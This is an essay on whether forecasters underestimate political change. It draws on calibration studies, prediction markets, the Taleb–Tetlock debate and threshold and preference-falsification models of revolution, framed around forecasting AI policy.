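The Good Judgment Project ended in 2015, but newer data from Metaculus show a similar pattern. Hoga and Lehmann examined 2,005 yes-or-no questions and separated events with a fixed date, such as elections, from events that could happen on any day before a deadline, such as the fall of a government. Forecasts for fixed-date events were close to well calibrated. When forecasters said 25%, these events happened 23.2% of the time. Unscheduled events with the same forecast happened only 17.1% of the time.

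New laws, treaties and moratoria are mostly unscheduled in this sense, so it matters why people overestimate them. The researchers' explanation, mentioned earlier, is impatience for an early score. They show how much this could matter. Let *q* be the true chance of the event and *e* the chance that it happens early. Suppose the forecaster cares (1 + *r*) times as much about a score she receives early. Under the Brier score, her best answer is not *q* but

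*G* = (*q* + *er*)/(1 + *er*)

If *q* is 30%, *e* is 20% and a forecaster gives early scores 50% more weight (*r* = 0.5), she does best by forecasting 36%. If *r* is zero, she does best by giving her honest estimate of 30%.

The gap between the two kinds of question remained after Hoga and Lehmann reweighted the forecasts to balance the topics and compared each of 202 active forecasters' own forecasts across the two kinds. They made these checks because elections made up a quarter of the forecasts on fixed-date events and under 3% of those on unscheduled ones, and because different people may choose to answer different questions. They estimate that an event that happens 30% of the time gets an average forecast of 32.9% if it has a fixed date and 36.4% if it does not.

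The gap might still come from an error of judgement rather than impatience. People may find it easier to imagine an event happening than to imagine months in which it doesn't. To test this, the researchers looked at a small number of questions that asked whether something would *not* happen. Forecasts on these were too low. Impatience would produce this result, because the answer that can come early on such a question is "no". The researchers think a mental bias would be unlikely to flip with the wording. A flip seems more plausible if the bias is a general tendency to expect events, since someone with that tendency would also give too little probability to an event not happening. The choice between these explanations makes little difference to the first premise of the argument about AI policy, because the published forecasts of unscheduled change were too high either way.

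These results have three limitations. Metaculus questions were not recoded, so "yes" does not always mean change, though for unscheduled events it usually does. Half of the forecasts were for less than about four months ahead. Only 3% of the forecasts on unscheduled events were about AI.

### Forecasts over decades

Status quo bias might appear only over longer periods, as small yearly risks accumulate. The forecasts that Tetlock and colleagues collected in 1988 and 1997 are a rare chance to check, because the last of them came due in 2022. The average errors were small, as noted earlier, and the breakdown by period shows no steady drift towards the status quo:

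| Period | New nuclear powers: frequency | Error of mean forecast | Border changes: frequency | Error of mean forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2% | +2 points | 10% | −3 points |
| 10 years | 10% | 0 | 13% | −1 |
| 25 years | 12% | +6 | 23% | −3 |

The errors are in percentage points, and a positive error means that people expected too much change. The largest error is an overestimate of nuclear proliferation over 25 years. Specialists on the subject overestimated it less than other participants did, which went against one of the researchers' hypotheses, that experts would exaggerate the dangers that make their field important.

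Border changes are the clearest case in these data of people expecting too little political change. The paper's text describes only the five-year error as statistically significant, although the 25-year interval in its results, from −5 to −1 points, also excludes zero. The rounding described earlier may have produced much of the error, since 65% of answers in the study were zero. If those zeros were rounded from beliefs that averaged 3%, the true mean forecast was about 2 points higher than recorded. That would eliminate the 2-point average error on borders and double the one on proliferation.

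Participants had some idea of which borders would move. Non-specialists gave the changes that happened an average 25-year probability of 41%, compared with 14% for those that didn't. Specialists on borders did no better, with 37% and 14%. So participants missed many individual changes but came close on the total. Judging them only on the changes that happened would be the selection error described in the previous section.

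The sample was small, with 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they judged about one country a minute. The 25-year record also includes a burst of related events in the former Soviet Union and Yugoslavia. These data can't support a strong claim in either direction.

### Competing with "no change"

Another way to test forecasters is to compare their accuracy with that of a simple rule, such as "nothing will change" or "the trend will continue". Such rules have often been more accurate. According to Tetlock and colleagues, experts in the research for *Expert Political Judgment* had trouble beating extrapolation from base rates on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. They add that critics have often exaggerated how badly the experts did.

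A forecaster who loses to a "no change" rule over many yes-or-no questions has, barring bad luck, given at least some events more than double their true chance, whether from a lean towards change or from noise. Suppose an event has a true chance *q* and she gives it a probability *p*. The rule always gives zero, so its expected Brier score is *q*, while hers is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Her score is better whenever *p* is above zero and below 2*q*. For an event with a 10% chance, any forecast between 0% and 20% beats the rule on average. A forecaster whose only fault was giving change too little probability would therefore still beat the rule.

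The comparison is less informative when people forecast quantities. The Forecasting Collaborative (2023), in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, gave teams of social scientists more than three years of past data and asked them to predict twelve monthly measures in the United States, including political polarisation, support for each party and racial bias. The study compared their forecasts with three mechanical methods: the historical average, a random walk (which starts from the latest value and adds random steps like those in the past) and a straight trend line. In the first contest, which began in May 2020 with 86 teams, the scientists clearly beat all three methods on one of the twelve measures. In the second, six months later, they did so on five. On average, they were no more accurate than 802 members of the public.

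This happened during the first year of the pandemic, when one might have expected rules based on the past to fail and people who understood society to do better. Departing from the simple rules didn't help the scientists much, but the result doesn't show whether they predicted too much change or too little. Scientists who used simpler models and relied on earlier data were more accurate.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and climate change. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Individual participants did not beat either a "no change" rule or a rule that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast did better than individual participants.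 There was weak evidence that it beat the "no change" rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly.

Yet the same forecasters badly underestimated AI progress. Three of the questions asked about language models' scores on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension). Another asked when an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and one did in July 2025.

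| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Specialists' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score reached | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score reached | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The rapid improvement of language models drove all four of these outcomes, so the superforecasters' errors are closer to one large miss than to four independent ones. Multiplying their probabilities gives about 1 in 32,000, but that calculation assumes independence. Still, the superforecasters have the best record on political questions, and the specialists were less wrong than they were.

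Those forecasters expected too much progress in climate technology, so they were not attached to the status quo in general. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the specialists' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did. Because the same forecasters underestimated change in one technology and overestimated it in another, a single correction for status quo bias would have made half of those forecasts worse.

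AI scores were also already rising in 2022, so the forecasters misjudged the speed of a trend, not whether things would change. That error can still affect policy forecasts, because someone who expects slow progress in AI will expect fewer accidents, job losses and other occasions for governments to act. She may then underestimate the chance of regulation even if she understands legislatures well. This is a better argument for raising some forecasts of AI policy than a general claim that political forecasters underestimate change. It applies only to forecasts based on an outdated view of AI, and by now many are not.

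### AI forecasters

AI forecasters have also given "yes" too high a probability. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had AI agents write 1,499 questions about events in the last months of 2025. About a third concerned regulation or US government policy. Models from OpenAI and Google then forecast the answers, using web research from late October. The answer was "yes" 29.2% of the time, while the models' average forecasts ranged from 37% to 42%.

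The models were still useful despite this bias. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate of the five, had a Brier score of 0.134. That is better than the 0.292 from always answering "no" and the 0.207 from always giving the true base rate, which nobody knew in advance. The model distinguished likely events from unlikely ones well enough to make up for overestimating how many would happen.

Bosse and colleagues did not recode their questions so that "yes" always meant change, so their results are not a clean measure of bias about change. Some questions ask about a clear departure from the status quo, such as whether New Zealand would recognise a Palestinian state. For others, such as whether coal would supply at least 16% of US electricity in a given month, "yes" might mean no change.

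In their results, when a question asked whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within about three months, the answer was almost always "no". Government bodies such as the European Union were especially slow. An announcement is evidence that a policy is coming, but much weaker evidence that it will arrive before a near deadline. A forecaster who confuses the two will overestimate change on short-term questions. Anyone who took Serbia's progress towards EU candidacy in late 2011 as a sign that it would succeed by December made this mistake.

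Developers can try to correct this bias toward predicting change by telling a model in its prompt to give the status quo extra weight. On questions like these, that would move the average forecast in the right direction, but a blunt instruction could also worsen forecasts that were already right. If it lowers every forecast of change by ten percentage points, it corrects a 40% that should have been 30%, but it also reduces a well-founded 12% for a sudden policy change to 2%.

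## Why rare shocks are hard to score

Forecasters might give too little probability to rare, large shocks even if they are right about ordinary changes or expect too many of them. The tournament results don't rule this out, and the Good Judgment Project can't settle it because its organisers avoided asking about events that looked very unlikely. It is also hard to test directly, because a forecaster who badly underrates such events can keep an excellent score for years.

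### How little a score reveals

Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening and a forecaster says 2%, less than half the correct figure. Her expected Brier score is 0.0484, against 0.0475 for someone who says 5%. The difference is (0.05 − 0.02)², or 0.0009. Saying 47% when the true chance was 50% would add the same amount to her expected score, though that error is much smaller in proportion.

The logarithmic score is more sensitive to proportions. Its expected penalty for saying 2% is

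0.05 × ln(0.05/0.02) + 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.98) ≈ 0.016

That is about nine times its penalty for saying 47% instead of 50%.

When shocks are rare, luck can outweigh the scoring penalties. Each time nothing happens, a forecaster who says 2% does 0.0021 Brier points better than one who says 5%. When a shock comes, she does 0.0579 points worse. She therefore leads until the first shock. If the true probability is 5%, there is a 36% chance that no shock has come after 20 independent questions, and a 26% chance that she still has the better score after 100. Switching to the logarithmic score changes the size of her lead or deficit, but the result still depends on the same few events. Under either rule, she leads after 100 questions if three or fewer shocks have happened.

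### How many questions it would take

Ignoring the ranking and counting the shocks is more efficient. If 200 independent events are each forecast at 2%, about four should happen if the forecasts are right, and about ten if the true chance is 5%. A tester could decide in advance to call the forecasts too low if eight or more happen. She would then wrongly reject accurate forecasts 5% of the time and, if the true chance is 5%, detect the underestimate 79% of the time.

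With only 50 questions, she would have to see four events before concluding that the forecasts were too low, to keep the risk of wrongly concluding this below 5%. She would then detect the underestimate only 24% of the time. If the true chance were 0.5% and the forecast 0.2%, she would need about 2,000 questions. A platform that closed ten suitable questions a year would take 20 years to supply the first 200.

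These figures assume independence, and political shocks are often linked. One war can bring down a government, close a border and produce an emergency law. If questions come in groups of *m*, and any two in the same group have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* questions supply roughly as much evidence as

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. Take 200 questions in 20 groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.5 inside each group. They are worth about 36 independent questions.

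A weak correlation among all the questions reduces the effective sample size even more. If every pair has a correlation of 0.05, one shock raises the chance of any other from 5% to only about 10%. Yet the 200 questions then provide only as much information as about 18 independent ones, and adding more questions could never raise that number above 20.

Links between events also make the typical record misleading. If ten events each have a 5% chance and can only happen together, a tester will see no shocks 95% of the time and ten shocks the rest of the time. She will usually conclude that a 2% forecast was high enough, and occasionally that it was far too low.

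### Shocks on record

Forecasters had given the best-known political surprises of the past decade some chance of happening. On 23 June 2016, the day of the Brexit referendum, odds on the betting exchange Betfair before the polls closed implied at most about a one-in-four chance of a vote to leave the European Union. That November, the final forecasts of Donald Trump's chance of winning the US presidency were 29% at FiveThirtyEight, 15% at the *New York Times* and 2% at *HuffPost*.

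Trump's victory was evidence against the lowest of these figures, since it was 14.5 times as likely under FiveThirtyEight's forecast as under *HuffPost*'s. Much of the disagreement among the models was over whether polls that were wrong in one state would be wrong in the same direction elsewhere. Suppose a candidate needs three states and has a 30% chance in each. If the states are independent, the chance of winning all three is 2.7%, but if they always move together, it is 30%. Forecasters can make the same mistake about a law that needs several legislators to change their minds if they treat those decisions as independent, since one event might move them all.

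Both votes had a fixed date and two plausible outcomes, so they provide little evidence about how people forecast events with a probability of a few percent. The capture of Nicolás Maduro is closer to a rare shock, because Polymarket traders had put its probability in the low single digits for weeks, but it is one of the thousands of events on which Polymarket lists contracts.

Forecasters have anticipated some shocks. Metaculus forecasters gave a Russian invasion of Ukraine better than even odds in the days before it began on 24 February 2022. By then the US government was publicly warning of an attack, so they read late signals well, but this doesn't show that anyone expected the war a year ahead. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) reports that Kalshi gave Trump a high chance of winning in 2024 when most polls pointed to a toss-up.

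Other predicted shocks never happened. In July 2012 economists at Citigroup put the chance that Greece would leave the euro within 12 to 18 months at about 90%. Greece is still in the euro. The Brier score for that forecast is 0.81, slightly worse than the 0.72 for the *New York Times* forecast on Trump. Forecasters can overestimate or underestimate the chance of a shock, and a few famous cases can't establish which error is more common.

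### What cheap contracts cost

Prediction markets supply far more cases. Most studies have found that bets on unlikely outcomes ("longshots") earn worse returns than bets on likely ones, a pattern economists call the favourite–longshot bias. If traders neglected unlikely events, longshots would be underpriced, and people who bought all of them would make money.

Bürgi and colleagues studied 46,282 Kalshi contracts traded between 2021 and April 2025, using prices from the last ten days before each market closed. People who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money. A 5-cent price implies a 5% chance, but a 60% loss at that price means, fees aside, that the contracts paid out only 2% of the time. This overestimate is the reverse of the error in the example above. The pattern held across many categories but showed signs of fading.

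On Polymarket, whether longshots lose money depends on the weighting. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that purchases below 10 cents lost about 19% of the money invested, and politics showed losses whether they weighted by money or by contract. But the confidence interval for the 19% included zero, and longshots made a profit when every event counted equally. Such uncertainty is normal for longshots. Someone who spends $5 on 100 independent, fairly priced 5-cent contracts will break even on average, but the standard deviation of her return is 44% of her stake, so a few surprises can turn a loss into a profit.

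Cheap contracts can be overpriced even when traders don't believe the events are likely, because a distant deadline ties up their money. Suppose an event has a 2% chance of happening within a year, the market pays no interest, and traders can earn 4% elsewhere. A "no" contract is then worth 94.2 cents to them (0.98/1.04), so they have no reason to push the price of "yes" below 5.8 cents. Bürgi and colleagues cite earlier research by Page and Clemen, who used this kind of discounting to explain overpriced longshots on InTrade long before contracts closed. Discounting matters for AI policy, where many contracts run for a year or more, but it can't explain much of the Kalshi result, which covers only the last ten days.

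Bürgi and colleagues show that modest disagreement among Kalshi traders and a small tendency to overstate low probabilities are enough to reproduce the losses. Kalshi's price scale may add to these losses, because the lowest possible price is 1 cent, even for an event with a 0.1% chance.

A price is also an imprecise guide to traders' average belief. In a model by the economist Charles Manski, which Bürgi and colleagues describe, traders put all their money on the side they prefer. A price of *p* is then compatible with any average belief from *p*² to 2*p* − *p*². At a price of 5 cents, the average belief could be anywhere from 0.25% to 9.75%.

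No single correction fits every market. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that calibration on Kalshi and Polymarket differs by subject. In Kalshi's political markets, larger trades were associated with more compressed prices, meaning prices too close to 50%. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) adds that favorite-longshot bias can change as settlement approaches, and that a market can forecast well overall while mispricing its least likely outcomes.

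Market data is the largest body of evidence on unlikely events, and most of it counts against the narrow claim. It has two weaknesses as a test of how forecasters treat sudden political change. The cheap contracts include bets on the weather and the Oscars, and a cheap "no" is a bet against change. The contracts also cover only events somebody thought worth listing, so they can't show whether forecasters neglect shocks that nobody imagined.

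### Asking for very small probabilities

In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, Morris (2023) says that people usually underweight or ignore a tiny risk, but give it too much weight when asked to think about it. If this is right, forecasts on platforms will tend to be too high for the shocks they ask about, while people who plan without considering a shock will implicitly give it a probability of zero. Both sides of the argument about status quo bias could then be describing a real effect.

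The wording of a question can greatly change the answer. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, describes how the institute asked several hundred members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100. Their median answer was 5%. When researchers asked the same people again and showed them a list of known small probabilities, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, the median fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower.

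The second number isn't necessarily better. When the researchers removed the smallest probabilities from the list, several people chose the smallest one left. They may have meant only that the risk was very low. As of that interview, the institute had not repeated the experiment with superforecasters or specialists, whose answers may shift less because they have more practice with probabilities.

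Comparisons can help when the answer is known. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez to estimate the chance that an American would die of a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000, close to Karger's figure of about 1 in 50,000. One example doesn't prove that comparisons work, but researchers can repeat the exercise with many causes of death and measure which way of asking works best. Pavel Atanasov was leading an experiment of this kind in 2024. Its first few hundred participants were more accurate with some formats than with others, though Karger warned that the result might not hold up.

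Political shocks have no equivalent of mortality tables, so applying even a method that works for bee-sting deaths to them requires extrapolation. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to the most extreme risks, because feedback is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find. Morris proposes testing forecasters in simulated worlds, where the true probabilities are known, and checking whether their judgments of tiny risks contradict one another. For now, the difference between published forecasts of 0.5% and 2% may reflect how the question was asked as much as any view about politics.

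### The dispute between Taleb and Tetlock

Even a perfect probability might be a poor guide to action. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme events, has made this objection to forecasting tournaments for over a decade, at first with Tetlock. Taleb and Tetlock (2013), in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, distinguish "binaries", which have a yes-or-no payoff, from "vanilla" exposures, whose payoff can take many values. An extract in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* gives the First World War as an example. A few observers saw that the great powers might fight, but almost nobody foresaw that the war would kill some twenty million people.

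Taleb's first premise is that harm depends on the size of an event as well as its probability. His second is that for wars, pandemics and financial crashes, size has a "fat tail", so the largest events account for much of the expected harm. Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, works out the consequence. Let *P* be the chance that harm exceeds some threshold *K*, and suppose that far out in the tail the chance of exceeding a size *x* falls in proportion to *x*^(−*α*). A smaller *α* means a fatter tail. The expected harm from events above the threshold is then

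*K* × *P* × *α*/(*α* − 1)

Suppose everyone agrees on a 2% chance of a war that kills more than a million people. Multiplying the probability by the threshold gives 20,000 expected deaths. The full expectation is 30,000 if *α* is 3, 60,000 if it is 1.5, and about 153,000 if it is 1.15. At 1 or below, the formula gives no finite answer, and *The Probability Conflation* (Taleb, Richman and colleagues, 2023) puts wars and pandemics well below 1. Deaths can't exceed the world's population, so the true expectation is finite, but it depends mostly on the very worst cases, about which there are few data. In a passage on fat tails in *Forecasting* (2020), Pasquale Cirillo cites Taleb's rule of thumb that anything with an *α* of 2.5 or less should be treated as practically unpredictable.

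Probability and expected harm can move in opposite directions. If the chance of a crisis falls from 4% to 2% while its average cost rises from $1 billion to $5 billion, the expected cost rises from $40 million to $100 million. A government would then be wrong to relax because a forecaster had correctly halved her probability.

In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) respond to an earlier attack by Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*. They say the forecasting tournaments were meant to improve intelligence analysts' answers to questions that would soon be settled, not to map the tails of distributions. They also argue that accuracy is useful whatever a decision-maker fears most, because it means fewer false alarms for each real threat detected. In their illustration, both groups of forecasters catch half of the real threats,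 but superforecasters raise a false alarm in 16% of the harmless cases and regular forecasters in 31%. With 10 real threats among 1,000 candidates, superforecasters would raise about 158 false alarms and regular forecasters about 307.

In the same illustration, however, a decision-maker who insists on catching 99% of threats must accept false alarms in 90% of harmless cases with the superforecasters and 96% with the others. Skill helps least when missing a threat is intolerable, the situation that worries Taleb.

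Tetlock and colleagues have a better argument against relying on precaution alone. Society can't prepare fully for every imaginable disaster, so someone has to decide which warnings to take seriously, and that means judging how probable each disaster is, even if nobody writes the probability down. Without that judgment, anyone with a frightening story about genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider could block them. They ask what a prudent US president would have done in autumn 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised his estimate of the chance of a pandemic from 1% to 10%.

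Taleb and colleagues reply that decision-makers need to know the shape of the whole distribution, and that skill at estimating *P* provides "no information" about expected harm. They ask for proof that refining the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would make a practical difference. They also deny that the two research programmes complement each other, and say the 2013 paper meant the opposite.

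Taleb is right that a probability doesn't determine an exposure, but saying it gives "no information" about one goes too far. In his own formula, expected harm is proportional to *P* when the tail has a known shape, so a forecast of 2% instead of 5% understates the harm by a factor of 2.5. The shape is seldom known, however. Tetlock and colleagues expect the benefit of their training and selection methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer, and say nobody knows how quickly. They also accept that studying extreme risks would require forecasts of whole distributions and scoring rules that severely punish errors in probabilities near zero.

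Neither side shows that forecasters underrate the probability of political shocks. Taleb argues that probability is the wrong quantity to measure, which could be true even if every probability were correct. His argument also applies to some political questions more than others. He counts a referendum as a yes-or-no event, but not its economic effects. Similarly, Congress either passes an AI law or doesn't, but the law might require a label on chatbots or shut down the largest training runs. A single 5% forecast for "any binding AI law" covers both. A developer or a campaigner would learn much more about what is at stake from separate forecasts for a labelling rule, a licensing system and a ban, although a ban would probably be too rare to score.

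## Why political change comes in jumps

The second premise of the argument about AI policy is that large political changes come abruptly, so past calm is weak evidence of future calm. Several theories explain why change is abrupt, and studies of government budgets support them. The theories are less useful for forecasting, because they can explain why change is sudden without showing when or how often it will come.

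### Thresholds

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter 1978) describes a hypothetical crowd of 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must riot before that person joins. One person has a threshold of 0 and will break a window alone. The next has a threshold of 1, the next 2, and so on up to 99. The first person's act brings in the second, those two bring in the third, and eventually all 100 riot. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person breaks a window and nobody follows. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51, but the number of rioters falls from 100 to one.

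The model applies to any choice between two options whose benefits or drawbacks depend on how many others choose the same one. Granovetter's examples include strikes, voting and migration. The model would also fit legislators who support an AI bill only after enough of their colleagues have.

Let *F*(*x*) be the share of people whose threshold is *x* or lower. If a share *r* of the crowd is rioting now, the share rioting at the next step is *F*(*r*), and the process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*. Granovetter applied this rule to crowds of 100 whose thresholds follow a normal curve with a mean of 25. As the standard deviation increases, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2.

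A forecaster would need extremely good data to tell those two crowds apart. Even if a pollster asked 1,200 people from the same population for their thresholds and got honest answers, the margin of error on the standard deviation would be about half a point. That is as large as the difference in standard deviation between the crowd with four rioters and the crowd with 100.

Whether a riot starts also depends on who happens to turn up. Granovetter considers a city where thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 99% and each crowd is a random sample of 100 residents. In 37% of crowds, nobody is willing to start. In another 14%, one person starts and nobody has a threshold low enough to follow. About half of all crowds have no rioters or only one, though the whole city would riot.

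A forecaster can still estimate how likely riots are without knowing anyone's threshold, using the number of gatherings expected and how often similar gatherings have led to riots before. If each gathering has a 10% chance of becoming a large riot, a town with one gathering has a 10% chance of a large riot, and a city with ten has a 65% chance of at least one. Granovetter suggests that this could help explain why the sociologist Seymour Spilerman found that the size of a city's Black population predicted racial disorders in 1960s America, but most other local conditions did not.

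Predicting a particular cascade would require data that researchers rarely have. *Modeling revolutions in networked societies* (2025), a study of the Tunisian revolution, points out that without access to individuals' thresholds, researchers have to rely on economic data that leave out how people influence one another. *Coupled catastrophes* (2014) makes a similar point about validating models that depend on private preferences and identity. Threshold models show that a small cause can have a large effect, but they don't give the probability of a cascade for any real country or bill.

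### Hidden preferences and the revolutions of 1989

The economist Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, explains why thresholds are so hard to observe under a repressive government. People who dislike the government pretend to support it while the opposition looks weak, which he calls preference falsification. Let *S* be the share of public support that a person expects the opposition to have, with influential people counting for more. Let *x* be the person's private view, from 0 (fully for the government) to 1 (fully for the opposition). The person sides publicly with the opposition if

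*F*(*S*) + *N*(*x*) > *f*(1 − *S*) + *N*(1 − *x*)

Here *F* and *f* are the social rewards of siding with the opposition and the government, respectively, and *N* is the satisfaction of expressing a view close to one's own. The rewards for joining either side increase with its support, so *F* grows and *f* shrinks as *S* rises. Each person therefore has a threshold at which they switch to the opposition. Private opinion can turn against a government for years, lowering these thresholds, while almost everyone still supports it in public. A slight increase in the opposition's apparent size can then start a cascade.

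As evidence, Kuran notes that even people with the most to gain from foreseeing a revolution failed to do so. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study found his position very secure. In the spring of 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the opposition from exile, privately told associates that the Shah would survive. Early in 1917, weeks before the Tsar fell, Lenin predicted in Switzerland that his generation would die before the revolution came to Russia.

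Kuran extended the argument to Eastern Europe in *Now out of Never* (1991). At his request, the Allensbach polling institute asked East Germans in February and March 1990 whether, a year earlier, they had expected such a peaceful revolution. Only 5% said yes, another 18% said yes, but not so fast, and 76% said it had taken them completely by surprise. These answers may understate the surprise, because people who know an outcome tend to remember having expected it.

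Historians of Germany also failed to predict its reunification. *The Element of Surprise* (U.S. Intellectual History Blog, 2016) recalls that in the autumn of 1989 the Princeton historian Arno Mayer assured his students that Germany would not reunify. His colleague Harold James had just published a book predicting that the two Germanys would probably always remain separate, and he changed the ending for the paperback.

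Germany reunified in October 1990. According to German History in Documents and Images' *Survey Results on German Reunification (1951–89)*, the share of West Germans who thought reunification would definitely or probably come in the foreseeable future was 43% in 1953, 7% in 1983 and 23% in 1989. The share rose as reforms began in the Soviet Union and Poland, but in 1989 it was still much lower than in 1953.

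Kuran concludes that revolutions will continue to surprise people, a claim he repeated in the title of a 1995 article, *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises*. Revolutions are easy to explain afterwards, because people no longer hide their grievances and many exaggerate how early they turned against the old government. Their timing is hard to predict because the evidence for it is in opinions that people keep private. The dissident Andrei Amalrik came closer than most to predicting the Soviet collapse, which happened in 1991, with his 1969 essay *Will the Soviet Union Survive until 1984?*

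Once protests begin, turnout gives forecasters more evidence. The political scientist Susanne Lohmann studied five cycles of protest in Leipzig between 1989 and 1991. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) summarises her argument that people learned from how turnout compared with their expectations. A small protest that was larger than expected could reveal deep opposition and make the next one much larger, while a big protest that fell slightly short could cause a movement to collapse. This is a reason for forecasters to revise quickly when turnout is surprising, but it is little help in forecasting a year ahead.

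Kuran's theory suggests one way status quo bias could arise. He argues that the typical citizen takes public loyalty at face value, and an observer who does this will underestimate the chance of revolution. A forecaster who starts from the historical frequency of revolutions is less prone to this error, because that frequency includes the revolutions that surprised everyone. She can't tell which government will fall, but the average probability she assigns can still be right.

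His cases can't show how common the error is, because he deliberately studied only revolutions that nobody anticipated. To measure how common it is, one would also have to study revolutions that people did expect and unpopular governments that survived when people expected them to fall.

The theory also fits dictatorships better than democracies. Czechoslovakia's official bulletin of opinion research warned pollsters that its contents were "not meant for the public", including their friends. In the United States, pollsters regularly publish what voters think about AI, so a forecaster can see much more of public opinion than anyone could in East Germany. Legislators and company employees may still hide their views, so a sudden shift among them is possible.

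### Statistical warnings of instability

Some researchers claim to give advance warning of upheaval. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) presented a model that distinguished unstable countries from stable ones two years ahead with over 80% accuracy. The researchers' CIA-funded project identified 141 episodes of instability between 1955 and 2003, including civil wars, failures of democracy and mass killings by governments. For 117 of these episodes, they compared the affected country with three stable countries from the same region and year.

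The model uses only four facts about a country: its type of political system, its infant mortality, whether at least four neighbours have armed conflicts, and whether the state discriminates severely against a minority. The political system mattered most. Other things being equal, the odds of instability were more than 30 times as high in partial democracies that were split between uncompromising factions as in full autocracies.

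To test the model, the researchers asked how an analyst would have done in each year from 1995 to 2004, re-estimating its coefficients from earlier data and ranking the world's countries by risk. Treating the riskiest fifth as warnings gives these results:

| Estimated risk | Instability began two years later | Remained stable |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest fifth | 18 | 233 |
| All others | 3 | 992 |

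The warnings covered 18 of the 21 outbreaks. Instability followed in 7% of the high-risk cases and 0.3% of the others, a 24-fold difference. The other 93% of the warnings were false alarms for the year in question. Predicting stability everywhere would have been right 98% of the time, compared with 81% for the model, but would have missed all 21 outbreaks. The test also somewhat favored the model, because the researchers had chosen its four variables using data up to 2003.

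These results are compatible with Kuran's claim, because the model identifies vulnerable countries but does not predict when their crises will start. About half of the countries that entered the riskiest tenth had an outbreak within five years, which corresponds to a steady risk of roughly 13% a year. Data from one year before an outbreak gave only slightly better accuracy than data from two years before, and data from four years before still gave 75% accuracy. If the data contained signs of when an outbreak would start, accuracy should have improved sharply as it approached.

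The model is even less informative about events like those of 1989. The researchers left out peaceful transitions to democracy, so most of that year's revolutions don't count as instability. Their model also puts one-party states in its safest category. An analyst using it in 1987 would have had little reason to single out East Germany.

Other researchers try to model timing more directly. *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (2014) uses "split-population" models, which allow that some countries may have no real risk of an upheaval and estimate the time until one for the rest. It uses the tipping-point theory to argue that a revolution needs some initial protest, and that the army's response then helps decide whether the revolution succeeds. A forecaster can watch for both, but by the time they appear, much of the warning time has gone.

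Sudden changes in armed conflict remain hard to predict, despite more data and computing power. According to *From Newswire to Nexus* (2025), the VIEWS early-warning system, which combines several approaches, still has difficulty predicting when conflicts will begin, escalate or end. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) finds that its model cannot capture outbreaks accounting for about 10% of deaths, and that these are hard for every model.

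Rare outbreaks of violence are hard to forecast partly because of the goals researchers set for their models. *The geometry of conflict* notes that a model designed to minimise its average error gains little by predicting a rare outbreak. Suppose a district has a 2% chance of fighting that kills 100 people and otherwise will have no deaths. A forecast of zero deaths is off by two on average, while a forecast of 100 is off by 98. Zero is the better single guess even for someone who knows the exact risk. The most likely outcome will therefore almost always be that nothing changes, so people who ask for it also need to ask for the probability of an outbreak.

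### Policy windows

Revolutions are an extreme case, and most policy changes happen within existing institutions. The political scientist John Kingdon explained how in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which drew on 247 interviews about US health and transport policy in the late 1970s. He describes three "streams" that develop largely independently:

- Problems compete for officials' attention, often because of an accident, a new statistic or a complaint about an existing programme.
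- Specialists develop proposals, sometimes years before anyone in power wants them.
- Politics changes with elections, the national mood and pressure from interest groups.

A policy window opens when a change in problems or politics gives advocates a chance to connect the two with a policy proposal, but someone still has to use that chance. In 1970 the Nixon administration was worried about rising medical costs and wanted a health initiative of its own. The physician Paul Ellwood offered it a version of prepaid group medical care, which had existed for decades, under the new name "health maintenance organization". Congress passed a law supporting such organisations in 1973.

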